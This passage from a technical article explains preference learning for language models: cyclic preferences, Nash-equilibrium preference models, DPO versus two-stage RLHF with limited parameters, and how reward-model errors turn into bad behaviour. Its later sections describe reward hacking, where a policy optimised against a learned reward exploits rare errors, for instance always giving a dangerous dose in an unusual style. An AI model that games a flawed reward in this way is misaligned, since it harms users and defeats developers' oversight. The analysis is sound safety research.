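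A single choice carried 0.33 bits about the size and direction of the gap together, but only 0.0001 bits about the size alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Gaze was related to the default term. For a given gap, looking at one bar for a second longer went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at a bar they have already decided to choose.

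Annotation platforms could easily record response times, but this experiment doesn't show that response times would reveal a hidden flaw, because every difference between the bars was visible. An annotator who never notices the wrong unit may take just as long as one who compares two equally good replies. Response times would be more useful for identifying careless annotators, or pairs that people find hard and an expert should examine.

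### Cycles from groups of people

Inconsistent percentages can also arise when every individual is consistent and attentive. Suppose three equally large groups rank the paracetamol replies as follows:

- ask, label, decline
- label, decline, ask
- decline, ask, label

Two thirds of people prefer asking to quoting the label, two thirds prefer quoting to declining, and two thirds prefer declining to asking. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. The log-odds of these preferences sum to 3 log 2 ≈ 2.1 around the loop, but a single score for each reply would require them to sum to zero. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies the same score.

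A small change in the population can completely change what a policy trained on a near-tie like this produces. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three types of people each care about a different pair of the three responses, and their preferences form a cycle. If the first type makes up 32% of the population and the others 34% each, the first response has the highest reward, and a policy that maximises reward gives only that response. If the first type makes up 34% and the others 33% each, the policy gives only the second response.

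### Modelling preferences without a score

Munos and colleagues instead propose learning a preference model, which takes two responses and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model can represent any set of percentages. It also avoids the projection, because its prediction for one pair need not be consistent with its predictions for others.

Without scores, "the best response" needs a new definition. Munos and colleagues look for the policy π that solves

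max over π, min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′),

where π′ is any rival policy. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. Against every rival, the equilibrium policy's response wins at least half the time. In the 32% example it chooses the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time, and in the 34% example 33%, 33% and 34%, so a small change in the population has only a small effect.

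Social choice theorists call this solution the minimax winner. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) write in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it always exists, and that it matches the reward-maximising policy when some reward function explains the preferences. To find it, they sample several responses from the current policy, have a preference model compare them, and use each response's share of wins as its reward. In the paracetamol cycle, if the chatbot asked too often, declining would win more comparisons and so earn a higher reward. The reward therefore changes with the policy, so developers have no fixed reward function to inspect.

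In Xing's A, B, C example, the Nash policy always gives A, because 60% of people prefer A to each of the others. Modelling preferences directly corrects the reversal that Bradley–Terry scores caused, but it can't help when the majority is wrong. If a well-formatted reply that gave a dose in the wrong unit won 55% of the votes against a correct one, the preference model would accurately predict those votes and the Nash policy would give the wrong dose. Xing likewise distinguishes estimating what people choose from recovering what they would value on reflection.

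Comparing every pair of K responses takes on the order of K² evaluations, and the order in which a language model reads two responses can affect its answer. The general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids both problems by giving each response a list of numbers. With two numbers, (a, b), the log-odds of i over j are

aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

Suppose each response i has a pair of numbers (aᵢ, bᵢ), and the log-odds that i is preferred to j are aᵢbⱼ − aⱼbᵢ. If b is always 1, the log-odds are aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the pairs for three responses are instead arrows of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart, then each response is preferred to the next, and the last to the first, with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that giving each response a list of 2K numbers is enough to reproduce any set of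 log-odds among K responses.

The model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in artificial cycles built from a dataset that rates responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry models. No ranking can get more than two of the three preferences in such a cycle right. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench judges each pair separately, so these gains don't show that people's preferences are cyclic.

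The model has trouble representing a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. In two dimensions, a response beats only those whose arrows lie within the half-turn anticlockwise from its own. The arrows in a cycle go all the way round, so no response can beat them all. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that more dimensions help, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle whose members no single response can all beat. This matters if three replies that differ only in style form a cycle and a fourth is the only safe one. The paper adds an ordinary score gap to the cyclic term, so that a high enough score can put the safe reply above the cycle. This hybrid raised accuracy on a newer version of the benchmark by 1.23 percentage points with a 2-billion-parameter base model.

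The extra freedom of these models also requires more data. If a single score per response fits the preferences, nine well-chosen pairs determine all 45 percentages among ten responses. A preference model with no restrictions would need data on all 45, because nothing links one pair to another. Neural networks fill in missing pairs by generalising from similar ones, but the cycle test no longer guarantees a single consistent way to do so.

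### Whether cycles are mistakes

A defender of scores can argue that cyclic preferences are errors a reward model should smooth out, perhaps because they are just noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani tested the noise explanation in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024), using response times from two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. People choose slowly when two options are nearly equal in value, which is also when noise is most likely to reverse a choice. Cycles that come from noise should therefore contain at least one slow choice.

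In the first experiment, participants broke weak transitivity in 21% of possible cycles, and in 54% of those violations every choice was faster than the participant's median. In the second experiment, the figures were 15% and 90%. A more careful analysis that assumes no particular form of noise also found that a substantial share of the violations reflected real preferences. Participants typically accepted a series of slightly smaller prizes for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a much larger prize, which returned them to their starting option.

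A person can have a stable preference and still reject it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, had people select the rules they wanted their choices to follow, then let them reconsider any lottery choices that broke those rules. Many revised their choices to follow the rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed that experiment and ran a new one with 451 people. They concluded that people see violations of transitivity as mistakes, but found no evidence that people see violations of independence, another axiom used to justify scalar reward, the same way.

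This supports correcting a cycle in one person's choices, preferably by showing it to that person. It doesn't apply to the three groups who disagree about paracetamol, because none of them has made a mistake. Developers have to decide how much weight to give each group, and a reward model that produces a tie or follows the latest sample does not weight the groups on any principle.

The same question applies to language models that label data in place of people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that the cycles in these models' choices come from a mixture of several consistent orderings. Developers could then fit a separate set of scores to each ordering. But the paper warns that its model may not be identifiable, so it tests the fitting procedure on simulated data. This warning is consistent with the earlier finding that choices between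 two responses generally don't reveal the types in a mixed population.

Treating cycles as errors is also a weaker defense of a single score than it seems. People can want their own choices to be transitive without wanting a crowd's log-odds to add up to zero. In Xing's A, B, C example, the majority preferences contain no cycle to correct, yet the fitted scores still put the second-best response first.

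## How limited model parameters restrict the reachable policies

A language model with a fixed number of parameters can't produce every policy. Developers may therefore not get the policy they want, even if a single score per response fits people's preferences and the comparisons determine every gap between scores.

### The unrestricted case

The second stage of RLHF maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. Taking logarithms of the exact solution, π_r, gives

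r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues use this to rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π_r. Each reward function therefore has exactly one optimal policy.

Conversely, every policy π that gives each response a positive probability is optimal for the reward function r = β log(π/π₀). With this reward, π₀ · exp(r/β) equals π, which adds up to 1, so Z(x) = 1 and the optimal policy is π. For example, the untrained chatbot asks 20% of the time, quotes the label 50% of the time and declines 30% of the time. If the company wants it to decline 90% of the time and give each of the other responses 5% of the time, the rewards at β = 1 are log(0.05/0.2) ≈ −1.4 for asking, log(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3 for quoting the label and log(0.9/0.3) ≈ 1.1 for declining.

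If two reward functions have the same optimal policy, the first equation shows that they differ by β log Z₁(x) − β log Z₂(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt. Adding a constant to the rewards for a prompt never changes the policy, because Z(x) cancels it. The map from rewards to policies is therefore one-to-one and onto, provided we treat rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt as the same and consider only policies that give every response a positive probability.

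Comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model leave only the same constant undetermined, so in this ideal case the reward function is identifiable as far as its use requires, and every such policy is reachable. This result assumes that β is known. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 at β = 1 lead to the same chatbot as scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 at β = 0.5.

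### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) relies on this correspondence to skip the separate reward model. It takes the usual loss for a comparison and replaces each score with β log(π/π₀), which gives

−log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

The unknown Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The quantity β log(π/π₀) is the policy's implicit reward, which starts at zero for every response. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and raises it more when the implicit reward ranks the two wrongly.

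DPO recovers the RLHF solution when the policy is unrestricted. For the paracetamol replies, the loss is lowest when both gaps in implicit reward are 1, which at β = 1 gives the same policy as before. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimum when the policy is unrestricted and every response has some chance of appearing in the comparisons.

The implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability, so the response with the highest implicit reward may not be the most likely. People prefer asking to quoting the label, but at β = 2 the optimal chatbot quotes the label 49% of the time and asks 33% of the time, because the untrained chatbot strongly favoured the label. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO tacitly assumes this never happens. The derivation above doesn't need that assumption, since two-stage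 RLHF would produce the same chatbot, but a developer who expects the preferred reply to be the most common could be disappointed by either method.

### When the policy has too few parameters

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) drops the assumption that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A reward function can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each prompt-response pair. As a policy's d parameters vary, its implicit reward moves along a surface with at most d dimensions. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the surface has at most 8 billion dimensions, while the space has about 10⁴⁷⁰ dimensions for the 100-token responses to a single prompt. The true reward will therefore typically lie off the surface.

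In that case, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface. Gopalan and colleagues prove that it picks the implicit reward whose predicted preference percentages are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair of responses weighted by how often people compared it. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to inconsistent preferences led to the same kind of projection, but here the projection occurs because the policy can't match people's preferences, even though they are consistent.

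Their example has one prompt, three responses and true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The gaps are the same as in the paracetamol example, so let the responses be quoting the label (2), asking (3) and declining (1). The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to

(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1).

At the starting point θ = 0, each response has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 2. Relative to declining, the implicit rewards are βθ for quoting the label and −βθ for asking. The corresponding true rewards are 1 and 2, so no θ can match both.

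Suppose most comparisons are between quoting the label and declining. DPO then mainly fits the reward gap between these two replies, which pushes βθ up towards 1. But the same parameter controls asking, so raising the probability of quoting, the second-best reply, lowers the probability of asking, the best one. Any positive θ lowers the expected reward below 2. At θ = 0.5, the chatbot quotes the label 51% of the time and asks 19% of the time, and the expected reward is about 1.88.

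Gopalan and colleagues also ran the example with different numbers of comparisons. They set the reward for declining to 0, so the figures below add 1 to their expected rewards.

| Comparisons (label–ask, ask–decline, label–decline) | Method | θ | Policy (label, ask, decline) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting policy | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 1.90 |
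| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 |

When the other two pairs are equally common, θ turns positive once label–decline comparisons are about 3.65 times as common as each of them. Neither more data in the same proportions nor a better optimiser helps, because the failure occurs at the exact minimum of the loss. IPO and DPOP, two variants of DPO, also moved θ in the wrong direction on the unbalanced data, though only to 0.10.

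The intended behaviour is always reachable, since at θ = −3 the chatbot would ask 95% of the time. DPO doesn't lead to that setting because it also uses the policy as a reward model, which predicts people's choices badly at θ = −3.

### What a separate reward model adds

Two-stage RLHF avoids the failure if its reward model can represent the true reward. The first stage then recovers the correct reward differences regardless of how often people compared each pair, and the second stage optimizes θ to maximize expected reward minus the penalty. At β = 1 the best value is θ ≈ −1.0, where the chatbot asks 67% of the time and the expected reward is 2.42. An exact second stage can't lower the expected reward, because the starting policy is always available and has no penalty. Any policy that beats it on the objective must therefore have at least as high an expected reward.

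The benefit comes from the reward model's ability to express more reward functions than the policy can. If the reward model could produce only multiples of (1, −1, 0), it would make the same projection as DPO, and the second stage would reach the same θ of 0.40 on the unbalanced data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves more generally that, without a reference policy, two-stage and one-stage training give the same policy when the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and optimisation is exact.

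*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) works out whether RLHF or DPO performs better with unlimited data, as measured by true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimal policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | Two-stage at least as good | Either can be better |

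DPO performs better in the top right because a poor reward model loses information that the policy could have learned directly from the comparisons. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the policy as it trains, doesn't always close the gap in the bottom left.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was restricted. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted, and also when both were. Shi and colleagues attribute the last result to their reward model being weaker than their policy. The experiments were small, with three runs each.

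The policy is more likely than the reward model to be the limiting factor, because it has more to represent. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists. Shi and colleagues show that the optimal policy therefore depends on a value for each token,

q(token) = β log E[exp(q(next token)/β)],

where the expectation is over how π₀ would continue, and the last token's value is the reward of the whole response. Suppose a reply's first word leads to a correct dose, worth 2, or a wrong one, worth −2. At β = 1 the word has a value of about 1.3 if the starting policy goes on to give the correct dose half the time, and about −0.15 if it does so only 10% of the time. The reward function is identical in both cases, but the policy must also encode how the starting model tends to finish its sentences.

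This mixing can slow learning even when both models are large enough. In a two-token task where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, Shi and colleagues prove that the squared error of a suitable reward model shrinks roughly as k log(d)/n with n comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks only as d/n. DPO learns more slowly because it has to fit token values, which are not sparse even though the reward is.

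### A repair with auxiliary variables

Gopalan and colleagues change DPO to aim for the two-stage solution without training a reward model. They start by asking which features of the reward matter to a restricted policy when β is large, which keeps the policy close to where it started.

In the three-response example, a small increase in θ changes the expected reward at a rate of (r(label) − r(ask))/3. For large β, two-stage training therefore chooses

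θ ≈ (r(label) − r(ask))/(2β),

and the reward for declining has almost no effect. Limiting the parameters thus makes the map from rewards to policies less injective as well as less surjective, because reward functions that differ by much more than a constant now lead to nearly the same policy.

The method, AuxDPO, makes use of this extra tolerance. It adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response, but allows only offsets that would leave the two-stage choice of θ unchanged. In the example, this means that quoting the label and asking must have the same offset, c. Measured relative to declining, the rewards now fit if

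βθ + c = 1 and −βθ + c = 2,

which gives c = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5. Since every percentage now fits exactly, it no longer matters how often people compared each pair. After training, the developers discard the offsets and keep θ.

At β = 1, the repaired policy asks 51% of the time and has an expected reward of 2.20 for both sets of comparisons in the table. That is well above DPO's 1.90 on the unbalanced data. It is below the 2.42 that exact two-stage training would achieve because the approximation behind the repair is accurate only when β is large. At β = 10, the two methods nearly agree, with θ = −0.050 and −0.053.

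For language models, Gopalan and colleagues use two offsets per comparison and replace the strict rule with a penalty calculated on each batch. They trained three models on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and tested them on RewardBench 2, checking whether each gave the preferred response a higher score than the rejected one. Changes in accuracy are percentages relative to the untrained model.

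| Model | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +14.3% | +32.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | +14.1% | +43.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | −8.2% | +18.4% |

On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4% of questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO also beat DPO when the training and test data came from the same benchmark, but by smaller margins.

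The explanation for these gains is less certain than the gains themselves. AuxDPO's advantage was significant when only the last layer was trainable, which fits the idea that it compensates for missing parameters. But an offset for each response could also help by absorbing mislabelled comparisons. The main tests compared AuxDPO only with DPO and its variants, so they don't show that it matches two-stage training on real language models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO also reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

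### Whether large networks can approximate anything

Neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any margin of error, some sufficiently wide network approximates the function within that margin. This rules out the claim that neural networks as a class cannot represent human preferences. It also means that developers who are free to enlarge a reward model can make it fit any scores for a finite list of responses.

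The theorem doesn't cover a network whose size is already fixed. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) stresses that such results concern networks of any width, and that the functions available to one fixed architecture behave differently. They often form a set that isn't closed, which means that a sequence of networks can get ever closer to a function that none of them equals. For example, two logistic units can compute

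(σ(x + h) − σ(x))/h,

which approaches the slope of the logistic curve as h shrinks. No choice of weights for two units gives that slope exactly, and the approximation needs output weights of ±1/h, or ±100 at h = 0.01. If developers cap the size of the weights, the set becomes closed, but then the network can't get closer to such a target than some fixed distance. The one-parameter chatbot is similar, in that it approaches a policy of always asking only as θ goes to minus infinity.

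*Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) shows that the set of functions a neural network architecture of fixed size can represent is not convex, so an architecture may be able to represent two functions but not their average. For example, if a company wanted to average the reward functions of two groups of annotators, its architecture might be able to represent each group's function but not the average. Some target functions also have no best approximation, because for any network, another of the same size is slightly closer to the target.

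These gaps may be harmless if the reward model can approximate the true reward closely enough for its use. If every score is within ε of the true one, the reward model correctly ranks any two responses whose true scores differ by more than 2ε. A policy trained on those scores is more sensitive to the errors when β is small, since they can multiply the odds between two responses by up to exp(2ε/β).

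Counting parameters shows that some policies are unreachable, but not whether any of them would be useful. Pollaci's *Spurious Valleys and Clustering Behavior of Neural Networks* describes networks as "typically non-surjective, with high-dimensional fibers", which means that many functions match no parameter setting, and those that match one usually match infinitely many. Since there are far more possible responses than parameters, almost every way of assigning scores to all of the responses is out of reach. But almost all of those assignments are patternless and wouldn't make a useful chatbot.

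Developers often save memory by fine-tuning only a small share of a network's parameters, which can limit what it learns much more than its size suggests. If they freeze everything except a final linear layer with 4,096 weights, they can choose the scores of at most 4,096 responses independently, and those scores determine all the others. Two responses with the same frozen features always get the same score. If the features are the same whether a dose calculation used pounds or kilograms, training the final layer can't teach the network to penalise the error, though training the full network might. When Gopalan and colleagues trained between 25% and 100% of their models' layers, accuracy tended to rise with the share trained, with smaller gains beyond 75%.

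Even when a good parameter setting exists, training has to find it. Pollaci gives explicit layer sizes above which the loss has no spurious valleys, which are regions of parameter space where a downhill search gets stuck above the lowest possible loss. This makes the loss easier to minimise, but a policy that minimises the loss can still be bad. With one parameter and unbalanced comparisons, DPO's loss has no spurious valleys either, but minimising it produces a chatbot that quotes the label more than twice as often as it asks for the child's weight.

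## How remaining errors in a reward turn into bad behaviour

Identifiability and reachability are exact conditions, and a real reward model at best comes close to meeting them. Coming close does not limit the harm, because training searches for the policy that scores highest, and an error that barely shows up in the data can determine what that policy does. The amount of harm depends on other conditions, such as where the policy runs and what the training data covered.

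### When the environment changes

Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. One reward function gives +100 for the first outcome and −100 for the second, while another gives 0 for both. The two functions differ only by redistribution over successor states, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. But in an environment where the first outcome has a 90% chance and the second 10%, the action is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 under the first function and 0 under the second.

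The theorem by Skalse and colleagues on new environments, mentioned earlier, generalises this example. Take any true reward function, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any target value for each action. Some reward function is then indistinguishable from the true one in the first environment and gives each action its target value on average in the second, wherever the outcome probabilities differ at all. With two outcomes, the calculation takes one line. If the first outcome has probability p in training and q afterwards, and the action's average reward has to move from m to t, the rewards for the two outcomes must differ by

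(t − m)/(q − p).

For the action's value to move from 0 to 80 when the odds go from 50:50 to 90:10, the rewards for the two outcomes must differ by 80/0.4 = 200, as in the example. If the odds shift to 51:49 instead, the rewards must differ by 8,000, such as +4,000 and −4,000. So a tiny change in the environment can do unlimited damage, but only if the learned reward can take extreme values. If developers limited rewards to between −100 and 100, a shift of one percentage point could change the action's value by at most 2.

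The theorem applies to every data source that leaves redistribution undetermined, including all the kinds of demonstrator discussed earlier. It requires rewards that depend on the next state. Restricting rewards to the current state and action would rule out redistribution but not potential shaping, which under that restriction can also change behaviour in a new environment.

There is also no guarantee if the new environment contains states that the agent could never visit in training, because the learned reward in those states depends on how the learning algorithm happens to generalise.

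### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards is a misleading measure of how much harm an error can do. For example, scores of (2, 1, 0) and (200, 100, 0) are far apart but rank every policy the same way, while (0.02, 0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0.02) are very close but rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that avoid this problem. The name is short for "standardised reward comparison", and the calculation has three steps:

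1. Remove the differences that never affect the ranking of policies, which are potential shaping and redistribution. One way is to pick any fixed policy π, calculate its value V in each state, and replace the reward R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states. Shaping changes V by exactly enough to cancel itself out.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that doubling every reward makes no difference.
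3. Measure the distance between the two standardised reward functions.

For a single prompt with π choosing at random, the first step just subtracts the mean score. In the table, the size in step 2 is the ordinary length, and step 3 takes half the ordinary distance so that the result is between 0 and 1.

| Scores (ask, label, decline) | Mean removed | Standardised | Distance from (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
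| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 2, 0, −2 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1 |

The distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies identically. When it isn't zero, it limits the damage. Suppose R₁ is the true reward, R₂ is the learned one, and training replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that does at least as well under R₂. Skalse and colleagues prove that the true loss satisfies

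J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where U is a constant that depends on the environment and on the version of the distance, but not on the rewards. They also prove a matching lower bound. For some pair of policies that fits the description, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

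The worst-case loss can be larger than the loss from maximising the learned reward. Suppose a chatbot can ask, quote the label or decline, with true scores of (2, 1, 0) and learned scores of (1, 2, 0). Switching from always asking to always quoting the label loses 1 in true return. But under the learned scores, a coin toss between quoting and declining is also no worse than always asking, since both have a return of 1. Switching to the coin toss loses 1.5 in true return, or 75% of the range from best to worst.

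Two reward functions at distance zero can still lead to different behaviour. For example, scores of (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) are at distance zero, yet they train different chatbots under a fixed KL penalty. The distance is also specific to one environment. The two reward functions that differed by ±100 are at distance zero when the odds are even, but their distance can be above zero when the odds are 90 to 10.

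Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. One version of their distance measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the return lost by optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD. Estimates in larger environments can be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two reward functions that differed only by potential shaping was 0.90 out of a maximum of 2, although the true distance was 0, probably because sampling noise can only increase the estimate. The estimates still ranked the other reward functions in the expected order. The larger practical obstacle is that the calculation needs the true reward, which developers have only in artificial tests.

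### Slightly wrong assumptions about people

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a small error in the learner's model of the demonstrator can move the learned reward a very large distance.

A learner that uses either of the two standard models of an imperfect demonstrator stays within a distance ε of the true reward if and only if the real person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward is within ε of theirs. People whose mistakes follow some other pattern may not meet this condition, even if their behaviour looks similar to what the model predicts.

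The discount rate is a good example, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the learner's discount rate, however small, can leave the learned reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, as long as actions have some influence on what happens next. In the table above, that was the distance between ranking "ask" first and ranking "label" first.

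The two-step chatbot shows how a wrong discount rate can lead to bad behaviour. An imperfect pharmacist with γ = 0.8 behaves as if the return were 2 for asking, 1 for quoting the label and 0 for declining. A learner that assumes γ = 0.79 could explain this behaviour with a reward of 160 for asking and −200 for the dose, since 160 − 0.79 × 200 = 2. If developers then train a chatbot on those rewards with the correct rate of 0.8, the return for asking is 160 − 0.8 × 200 = 0, so the chatbot quotes the label instead. A learner that assumed the correct rate could have inferred equally strange rewards, 162 and −200, without harm, because they differ from the true rewards only by potential shaping.

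If the developers had also used γ = 0.79 for training, the two mistakes would have cancelled out and the chatbot would still have asked. The error also depends on the size of the rewards. With a dose reward between −10 and 10, the same mistake about γ changes the return from asking by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate accept that some of their results might not hold if the candidate reward functions are limited to a set that includes the true one.

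A learner with slightly wrong transition probabilities has the same problem, for the reason given by the transfer theorem. If its model has 51% of parents coming back when the real figure is 50%, large rewards and penalties that cancel in the model will not cancel in reality. But a wrong estimate of the demonstrator's randomness (the temperature λ) does no harm by this measure, because it changes only the scale of the learned reward.

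Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of the demonstrator is robust to small errors in the observed behaviour. For example, at λ = 1, a demonstrator with scores of (10.01, 10, 9.99) asks 33.7% of the time and declines 33.0% of the time. With scores of (9.99, 10, 10.01), those percentages are swapped. An error of less than one percentage point in the observed behaviour can therefore make one set of scores look like the other, although the two are as far apart as reward functions can be.

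The person in the example barely cares which reply they give, and acting on the opposite scores would leave them only 0.02 worse off. The distance still counts this as a total failure because it standardises the scores first. For the imperfect pharmacist who asks 67% of the time and declines 9% of the time, an error of one point would not reverse the scores. Skalse and Abate's longer article also cites encouraging experiments by Chan and colleagues from 2021, in which a wrong model of the demonstrator caused large errors in the learned reward, but a less wrong one caused smaller errors.

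### Errors where the training data are thin

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like those it learned from, but a policy trained on the reward model produces different data. In a LessWrong post about a 2025 conference paper co-written with Leon Lang and four others, Lukas uses the term "error–regret mismatch" for a reward model that has low average error but whose best policy has high regret.

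For example, give the paracetamol chatbot a fourth reply, which states a dangerous dose in an unusual style.

| Reply | Share of training data | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the weight | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Quote the label | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Decline | 29.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous dose in an unusual style | 0.01% | −8 | 3 |

The learned score is exactly right for 99.99% of the data. The average error is 0.0001 × 11 = 0.0011, or about 0.01% of the range of the true scores. But a chatbot that maximises the learned score always gives the dangerous dose, which is the worst possible policy.

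Lukas and colleagues call a data distribution safe, for an error limit ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with a regret below L. They measure the error as a share of the range of true rewards, and the regret as a share of the range between the best and worst returns. If every state–action pair has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough ε always makes the distribution safe. It is enough that

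ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · (share of the rarest pair) · L,

and the limit can't be loosened by more than a factor of √2 in general.

This guarantee is nearly useless for language models because it depends on the share of the rarest pair. In the example, with L = 0.5, the average error would have to be below 0.01% of the range, since raising the dangerous reply's reward from −8 to 2 is enough to make it tie for first place. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses, so the rarest can make up at most one part in 10⁴⁷⁰ of the data, and no reward model could have an error small enough for the guarantee to apply.

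If developers fix the error limit ε in advance, one bad policy is enough to make the data unsafe when its behaviour makes up less than a share ε of the data. Lukas and colleagues prove that every possible data distribution is unsafe when there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no behaviour in common. For example, suppose a chatbot could give harmful answers in 100 styles, such as different languages, or text with a cat emoji in place of every space. Whatever the training data, at least one style makes up no more than 1% of them. With an error limit of 1%, a reward model could therefore be wrong about every answer in that style by as much as the full range of true rewards and still meet the limit, if it was accurate about everything else.

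These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model would pass the test, but they don't show that training would produce one. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in English may well also penalise harmful answers that contain emojis, and Lukas acknowledges that deep learning often does much better than the worst case. Still, low average error alone doesn't show that a reward model is safe to optimise. There must also be some reason to believe that it generalises to rare responses.

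### What a penalty on the policy can and can't do

The KL penalty is meant to help by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Suppose the starting chatbot gives the four replies in the same proportions as the training data. At β = 1, the trained chatbot gives the dangerous dose only 0.06% of the time, instead of always. But if the learned score for the dangerous reply were 10.4 instead of 3, the chatbot would give it half the time even with the penalty, and the average error would still be under 0.02% of the range.

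Rarer replies make this worse. If a reply is ten times as rare, its learned score has to rise by only log 10 ≈ 2.3 to keep the same probability after training at β = 1, while the weight of the error in the average falls tenfold. Lukas and colleagues prove a general version of this for RLHF. If, for every prompt, the starting policy gives some bad reply a low enough probability, a reward model can accurately predict people's choices on the starting policy's replies, and training on it can still produce a policy with high regret. This condition is easy to meet because a language model gives nearly all possible replies a tiny probability.

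They also show that if the data cover everything and the starting policy isn't already the best for the penalised objective, a small enough average error guarantees that training improves on the starting policy's true return. The required error may again be far too small to achieve.

A firm limit on the learned scores helps more. In the exact solution for the trained policy, no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(range of scores/β). If the scores span at most 10 and β = 2, the dangerous reply's probability can't exceed 0.0001 × e⁵ ≈ 1.5%, however wrong its score is. At β = 1 the same calculation gives more than 100%, so it doesn't constrain the reply. The larger β also weakens the intended change in behaviour.

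A cleverer learner cannot avoid the problem entirely. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learner there is some true reward that forces a regret of at least the order of

√(Cε) + R_max · √(C · log|F| / N).

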